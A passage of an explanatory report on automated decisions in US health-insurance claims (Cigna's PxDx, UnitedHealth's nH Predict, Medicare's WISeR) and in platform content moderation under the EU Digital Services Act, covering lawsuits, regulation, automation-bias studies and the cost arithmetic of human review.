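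The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. The rest of the case concerns how Cigna made its decisions, and the patients could win it without proving that Cigna should have paid for any of the tests. Three of the six original plaintiffs lost their place in this part of the case because Cigna produced a sworn statement that PxDx had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence against it. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* points out that a patient has great difficulty proving that an algorithm handled a claim when the insurer says it did not.

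A fourth plaintiff left in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Two remain, and only Samantha Dababneh still has a claim under California law. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It also proposes that the patients ask the court by 29 October to let them represent everyone whose claims PxDx refused, with arguments on that request continuing into March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the first suit, no court has decided whether signing refusals in batches was lawful.

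### Cheap refusals and expensive appeals

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test.

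Few patients would go to that much trouble for $350. If an appeal takes four hours and succeeds half the time, the patient gets back an average of about $44 for each hour spent. Many people also don't know they can appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

The payer's average saving from refusing a claim is:

saving per refusal = c × (1 − a × w) − a × h

Here c is the amount of the claim, a the share of patients who appeal, w the share of appeals that succeed, and h the cost of handling an appeal. Suppose a test costs $200, an appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle, and every refusal is wrong, so every appeal succeeds. If 5% of patients appeal, the insurer still saves an average of $175 per refusal. The saving disappears only when 40% appeal. Appeals this rare can't make an insurer careful, even if every one is decided correctly.

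Appeal rates vary widely between types of insurance. Customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data Rogin reported on PBS News Hour. Medicare Advantage is the private version of the public insurance for older Americans. In 2023, its insurers refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests to approve care in advance, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

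That means insurers reversed about 310,000 refusals, roughly one in ten of the total. Another 2.8 million went unchallenged, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so 80% is probably too high an estimate for the rest. Some successful appeals include documents that the first request lacked, so the original refusal may have been reasonable. But if a quarter of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, that would be 700,000, more than twice the number reversed on appeal.

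### nH Predict and WISeR

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a different kind of software. According to Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, it compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

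UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps staff plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules. The best evidence against this is a 2023 internal target, which Potter cites, to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, or less than five hours for a 20-day prediction. Employees who risk discipline for missing such a target have little freedom to depart from the prediction, even if they are formally allowed to.

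The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but appealed only about 0.2% of refusals. Out of 1,000 refusals, that would be two appeals, usually both successful, which is almost no evidence of whether the other 998 refusals were wrong. The 0.2% also matches the general appeal rate for 2021, so it may not describe nH Predict's patients.

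The lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare could cover thousands of people in 21 states (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). In March 2026, a federal judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the software (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*). Those documents could show how often staff departed from the software's predictions, which would be better evidence than the appeal rate.

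Medicare itself began using AI in this way in January 2026. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme operates in six states and applies to treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Private technology companies check advance requests for these treatments against Medicare's coverage rules. Doctors can skip the request, but then face a review before Medicare pays.

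| System | What the software determines | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx | Whether the codes for the test and the condition match Cigna's list. It pays the claim if they do. | A medical director signs the refusal if they don't. |
| nH Predict | The number of days of care the patient is likely to need. | Staff decide when to end coverage, allegedly under pressure to follow the prediction. |
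| WISeR | Whether a request seems to meet Medicare's coverage rules. | A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. |

WISeR requires a clinician to make any decision to refuse a request, but this does not by itself ensure that the clinician reads the file, and the payment scheme gives the companies a reason to hurry the clinician. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent. If the share were 10%, refusing a $5,000 procedure would earn a company $500, while five minutes of a clinician's time would cost it $12.50. Medicare also adjusts the payments for quality and lets doctors resubmit refused requests, which should discourage careless refusals.

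### What the law requires of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the law that most directly addresses a case like PxDx. It bars any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from refusing care on grounds of medical necessity, so Cigna's argument about the word "algorithm" would not help. A licensed professional has to make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history, where it applies, and individual circumstances. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim and never opens the file could hardly meet that requirement.

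However, the law sets no minimum review time, and an insurer could technically comply by displaying a summary next to the signature button. The law is also hard to apply to employers that pay their staff's claims themselves, because ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state rules for such plans. Judge Drozd held that ERISA prevents patients from using California's unfair competition law to recover lost benefits. The law firm Reed Smith notes that courts have let patients seek orders to change an insurer's practices, and that more states are proposing laws on AI in claims review.

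In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. European data protection authorities say that token human involvement does not take a decision outside this rule, so a company could not rely on a doctor's signature that was only a formality.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. By that reasoning, PxDx's mismatch result would probably count as the decision, since the doctors relied on it almost entirely. A prediction from nH Predict could count too, if staff had to stay within 1% of it.

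Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract, though stricter conditions apply to health data. Where the contract exception applies, patients have a right to human review, but they must request it, which puts the burden back on them, as an appeal does.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A screen for approving 50 refusals at once would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The EU has postponed the requirement for this type of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and it may not cover PxDx even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for health insurance but does not clearly include a private insurer's handling of claims,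 and its definition of AI excludes simple rules written entirely by people.

California's privacy regulator has written a useful definition of human involvement. Under its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Cigna's doctors had the authority, but by ProPublica's account they had neither the information nor the time, so PxDx would count as fully automated by this definition. The final rules cover decisions about health care services but no longer mention insurance, and the underlying privacy law exempts much medical data, so the definition may not apply to insurers, though other lawmakers could copy it.

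### Whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Giving reviewers more time is necessary, but experiments suggest it isn't enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they classified 46% correctly, and inexperienced radiologists classified only 20% correctly. These specialists had the image in front of them, which is much more information than a claims reviewer gets from a code on a list.

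Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan on six cases, with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no errors.

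The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. With 28 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency. Participants also had enough time to form their own view first, unlike a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim.

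The effort it takes to disagree may matter as much as the time available. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI labels on images. They accepted more wrong labels when they had to correct each error they flagged. A medical director faces a similar choice, because signing a batch of denials takes one click, while overturning one means opening a file.

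Managers can also discourage careful review by pressing doctors to work faster. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), the former medical director Debby Day describes a separate Cigna process in which nurses prepared the cases. She found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. One listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation that would almost certainly have been refused if Day hadn't corrected the error. Cigna tracked its doctors' minutes, and Day says her bosses told her to work faster. This is one former employee's account.

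An insurer could test whether its doctors' review has any effect by adding 200 claims that clearly deserve payment to each month's batches of proposed refusals, then measuring the share that the doctors approve for payment. If they signed all 200 refusals, their review would not be catching even clear errors.

### The case for automatic decisions

Without software, an insurer would have to hire far more staff or make patients and doctors wait. Spending five minutes on each of the 4.7 million claims that PxDx may have paid in two months would take about 390,000 hours, the work of nearly 1,200 people over the same period. The patients would have gained nothing, since their claims went through anyway, and premiums or fees would have had to cover the extra staff.

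Software is also more consistent. It gives two people with the same codes the same answer, whereas two doctors may disagree, or one doctor may decide differently at the end of a long day. Outsiders can check a written list, and a mistake in it can be fixed for everyone at once. But consistency also makes a bad rule more harmful, because the rule is applied to every patient it covers. People do not necessarily do better. In van Terheyden's case, the second doctor had the patient's records and still gave a circular reason for refusing.

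Some refusals protect patients as well as save money. Muney said PxDx was meant to stop unnecessary or even harmful care. An unneeded test can lead to further tests and treatment. Paying every bill automatically would remove that protection and raise costs for everyone in the plan.

The case for automation is therefore strongest for approvals. If software wrongly approves a $200 test, the plan loses $200 and can find the mistake later in its own records, whereas the loss from a wrong refusal falls on a patient or doctor, who may never challenge it. SB 1120 and WISeR both reflect this difference by letting software approve requests but reserving refusals for people. Under that rule, people would have had to review 6% of the PxDx claims, at about $12.50 each.

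## Content moderation: rules for millions of automated decisions a day

California lets software approve insurance claims but requires a professional to make every refusal on medical grounds. Large websites restrict too many posts and accounts for a person to make each decision. In the European Union, platforms reported 3.8 billion restrictions on posts, product listings and accounts in the six months to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. EU law lets platforms automate these decisions but requires them to explain each one, publish their error rates and involve people in handling complaints.

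### From known files to human reviewers

Platforms screen posts in stages, with the cheapest checks first. Software reduces each image or video to a short code, called a hash, that hardly changes when someone resizes the file. It then compares the hash with those of files that people have already banned. This catches copies of known child abuse images and terrorist videos, but it can't detect new ones.

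Small classifiers, each trained for one job such as spotting spam or nudity, score every post. The platform removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores and sends the rest to a person. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has long combined AI detection with reviewers from contractors such as Accenture, and recently began testing tools built on large language models.

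A language model can read the platform's written policy along with the post. When the policy changes, the platform only has to change the prompt, while a classifier usually needs new training examples. The model can also use context, for instance to recognise when someone quotes a slur to complain about it. When language models were expensive, it made sense to run them only on posts that a classifier had flagged. At lower prices, platforms can run them on a much larger share of posts.

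### The cost of reading every post

At Luna's price after the July 2026 cut, checking one post costs about $0.0002, with 1,000 tokens for the post and policy and 10 for the answer. Screening 100 million posts a day would cost about $21,000 a day, compared with $106,000 at the launch price. A person who takes 30 seconds per post and earns an assumed $15 an hour costs 12.5 cents a post, almost 600 times as much. Reading all 100 million posts each day would take about 104,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

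Real costs can be higher, because many policies are longer than this and posts often contain pictures. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models on finding videos that advertisers would not want their ads to appear beside. The visual input accounted for most of the cost, though every model was still much cheaper than human reviewers.

Mistakes can cost more than the screening. Suppose 0.29% of posts are hateful, and the model flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest.

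| Posts per day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 hateful | 261,000 | 29,000 |
| 99.71 million harmless | 997,000 | 98.71 million |

The model wrongly flags about a million posts a day, or 79% of all the posts it flags. Having people check every flag for 30 seconds would cost about $157,000 a day, more than seven times what the model costs.

A platform therefore has to choose which cases to send to people. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate when the language model is likely to be wrong, and weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of review. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask a person when

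p × L > r

where p is the probability of a mistake, L its cost and r the cost of the review. If a mistake costs $5 and a review 12.5 cents, a person should see every case with more than a 2.5% chance of error. If the platform counts only its own loss, say 50 cents, the threshold rises to 25%, and users bear the cost of the extra mistakes.

### Language models as moderators

Many tests of AI moderators use collections with a far higher share of hateful posts than a real platform has, which makes the task look easier. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) instead used 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, each labelled by three native speakers. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% were hateful, the share used in the example above.

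No model could reliably separate the hateful tweets from the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught a large share of them, but only by flagging many harmless tweets as well. The prompt may explain some of this, since its definition of hate included subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, while the human labellers looked for direct attacks or support for violence. Newer models may do better.

The smaller classifiers often mistook general rudeness for hate, but they ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Out of 100 million posts, that top group would contain 3.2 million, of which about 145,000, or one in 22, would be hateful. Paying people to read all 3.2 million would cost $400,000 a day, while Luna could do a first reading for less than $700.

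Performance varied greatly by language. The best classifier's ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. The score also falls when hateful tweets are rarer, so the gaps partly reflect how common such tweets are in each language. Meta (2026) says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. These figures don't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

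The human labellers were also inconsistent. Their agreement on whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a model that disagrees with the majority label is not always clearly wrong. A single model might apply a policy more evenly than thousands of reviewers, but at the setting Tonneau and colleagues used, GPT-5.1's answers are partly random, and it can label the same tweet differently the second time.

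The largest models may not be worth their price. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark that includes posts that break several rules at once and rules that change, found that models such as GPT-5 scored near the top but were slow and expensive. It concludes that cheaper models can handle most routine posts. One of these, Gemma-3-27B, averaged 0.58 on one of the two tasks, using a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were right. That may be enough for sorting posts into queues, but it is too low for removing them without a further check.

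*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that, in Meta's own tests, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The statement doesn't include the underlying error rates or results by language. Even if the 13% figure is right, a system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 15% more decisions than people makes about as many mistakes in total.

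### Fewer moderators at Meta and TikTok

In 2025 Meta narrowed its automatic searches to illegal content and the most severe violations, saying that it wanted to make fewer mistakes. In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for more of its moderation and rely less on outside contractors. Meta said that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

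Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company wanted to raise this share to more than 90% for certain formats by the end of the year. Despite Hutchinson's headline, automating 90% of reviews does not necessarily replace 90% of the staff. If the easiest 90% of cases take ten seconds each and the rest take three minutes, automating the easy ones saves only a third of the hours.

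Many moderators lost their jobs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported in August that cuts at the two companies affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described dismissed workers who were fighting back. Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and that wrongly punished users found it harder to get help. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

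After hackers took over her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. The Next Web (2026) reports that she sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta staff, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, wrote that people with disabled accounts are "often unable to appeal". Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) covers a similar case.

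Cheap AI also gives platforms more to check. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons whenever it restricts a post or an account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must contain: the restriction, the facts behind it, whether the platform used automation, the law or rule that the content broke, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to the Commission's public database.

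The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes platforms' duties for their moderation systems as a whole. Platforms must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months, describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

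Users can complain to the platform, which must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automation alone. They can also go to an independent dispute body, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. Unlike California's law on insurance claims, the DSA requires human involvement only after the moderation decision, and only if the user challenges it.

### Decisions, appeals and missing data

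The table combines the database totals with figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) and from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), a study of the eight largest social media platforms.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions by all platforms | 3.8 billion | Six months to early September 2026 |
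| Share fully automated | 43% | Six months to early September 2026 |
| Restrictions by the eight largest social media platforms | 630 million | Second half of 2025 |
| Decisions that users appealed to the platform | 165 million | Two years to February 2026 |
| Share of those that the platform reversed | 30% | Two years to February 2026 |
| Closed cases in which dispute bodies overturned Facebook, Instagram or TikTok | 52% | First half of 2025 |

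The 43% figure is a poor guide to social media because online shops dominate the database. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *DSA Transparency Database*, a personal site that repackages the records under the same name.

If platforms made decisions at the 2026 rate throughout the two years, users appealed only about 1% of them. As with insurance claims, the reversal rate among appeals is probably higher than the error rate among all decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that platforms often fail to supply the disputed content, in which case the centre decides for the user by default. If the dispute bodies' 52% includes such cases, it overstates how often the platforms were wrong. But Glismann's *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (2026) reports that the centre has also found platforms'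 decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases.

Human review of appeals is affordable at this scale. The 165 million appeals come to about 226,000 a day, which would occupy about 2,350 people at five minutes per appeal. The DSA sets no minimum review time, and at 30 seconds per appeal the work would need only 235 people.

Trujillo and colleagues found problems with the data from all eight platforms. Decisions typically took about a day or less to appear in the database at YouTube, LinkedIn and Snapchat, but 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period. YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier studies had found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but described their decisions in the database as not fully automated.

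The Commission introduced a common format in July 2025 to make such comparisons easier, but it was still discussing inconsistencies with platforms on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Better formatting won't fix the database's main limitation, which is that entries describe decisions without including or identifying the posts. Outsiders can therefore count restrictions but can't check whether they were right.

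### Auditing samples instead of every case

As with Cigna's refusals, an auditor who can see the posts needs only a small random sample. In the earlier example, an auditor who checked 2,000 random flags would find that about 79% were wrong, give or take two percentage points. At five minutes each, the checks would cost about $2,500. The sample doesn't have to grow with the platform, so 2,000 flags would also be enough for a platform with a billion posts a day.

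Measuring what the system misses is much harder. Only about one in 3,400 unflagged posts is hateful, so an auditor sampling at random would have to read about 340,000 posts to find 100 hateful ones, which would cost about $43,000 even at 30 seconds per post. The auditor can save money by checking more of the posts that scored just below the threshold for a flag, but this won't reveal hateful posts to which the model gave very low scores.

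To be useful, published error rates also have to report wrong flags and missed violations separately. The system in the example is about 99% accurate overall, although 79% of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.7% accurate but would miss every violation.

Error rates also have to be separated by language. A platform could wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless posts in its main languages and 10.5% in a language that makes up 5% of its traffic, and still report an average of 1%.

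Scott and Jahangir say that the yearly risk reports and audits under the DSA compare companies' performance with the risks named in the law, but don't address whether companies keep users safe. Auditors sometimes object. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub as non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, yet the site again refused to check every visitor's age. Fines may have more effect. The Commission has fined the online shop AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

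Even a perfect audit would not have helped Rodney, who needed someone to look at her account. Sampling can replace individual review where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, such as wrongly hiding a comment, but a person needs to review each case before an account is deleted or someone is reported to the police. If one flag in 1,000 would lead to a deletion, spending five minutes reviewing each of those flags would cost about $1,600 a day, less than a tenth of the cost of the screening. Meta says that people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts and in reports to the police, which would still allow software to disable an account before a person reviews it.

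### Free expression and the cost of delay

Cheap screening can threaten free expression because platforms may use it to screen more posts. At 12.5 cents a post, a platform has good reason to check only posts that users report or a classifier flags, but at 0.02 cents it can check every post against every rule, including minor ones. If the price falls by 80% and a platform screens five times as many posts, it spends the same amount but wrongly flags five times as many, unless accuracy improves.

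*DSA* (Szczepanski, 2026) argues that the law has already made automatic moderation stricter. The database can't confirm this because it has no figures from before it opened in September 2023. The Commission says that platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not to remove content reported as illegal. The law could still have influenced these decisions, since a platform can write its terms broadly to avoid legal trouble.

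Germany's earlier law on illegal posts is some evidence against the fear that platforms will remove too much. It allowed fines of up to €50 million, but Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than in languages not covered by such a law. However, the fines imposed were mostly for poor reporting and procedures, and screening was more expensive then.

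Moderating too little also harms people. Five months after they were posted, 80% of the hateful tweets in that study were still online, including open calls for mass violence. Violent tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful ones. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that weak moderation is most dangerous in the Global South, where online abuse has turned into offline persecution. Abuse can also drive people out of public discussion, so leaving it up can also limit free expression.

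Tonneau and colleagues argue that AI should rank posts and people should make the moderation decisions. In their simulation, three reviewers check each high-ranking tweet, and each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would prevent about a quarter of the exposure to hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue. The simulation assumes that reviewers act before the tweets spread further. It also uses reactions from the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure prevented, so a real system would probably achieve less for the same money.

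A platform that can't review posts that quickly could show a suspicious post to fewer people until someone has checked it. This limits the harm if the post is dangerous, and if it isn't, the restriction is easier to undo than a removal. But users may not notice that their audience has shrunk, so the DSA requires a statement of reasons for reduced visibility as well as for removals.
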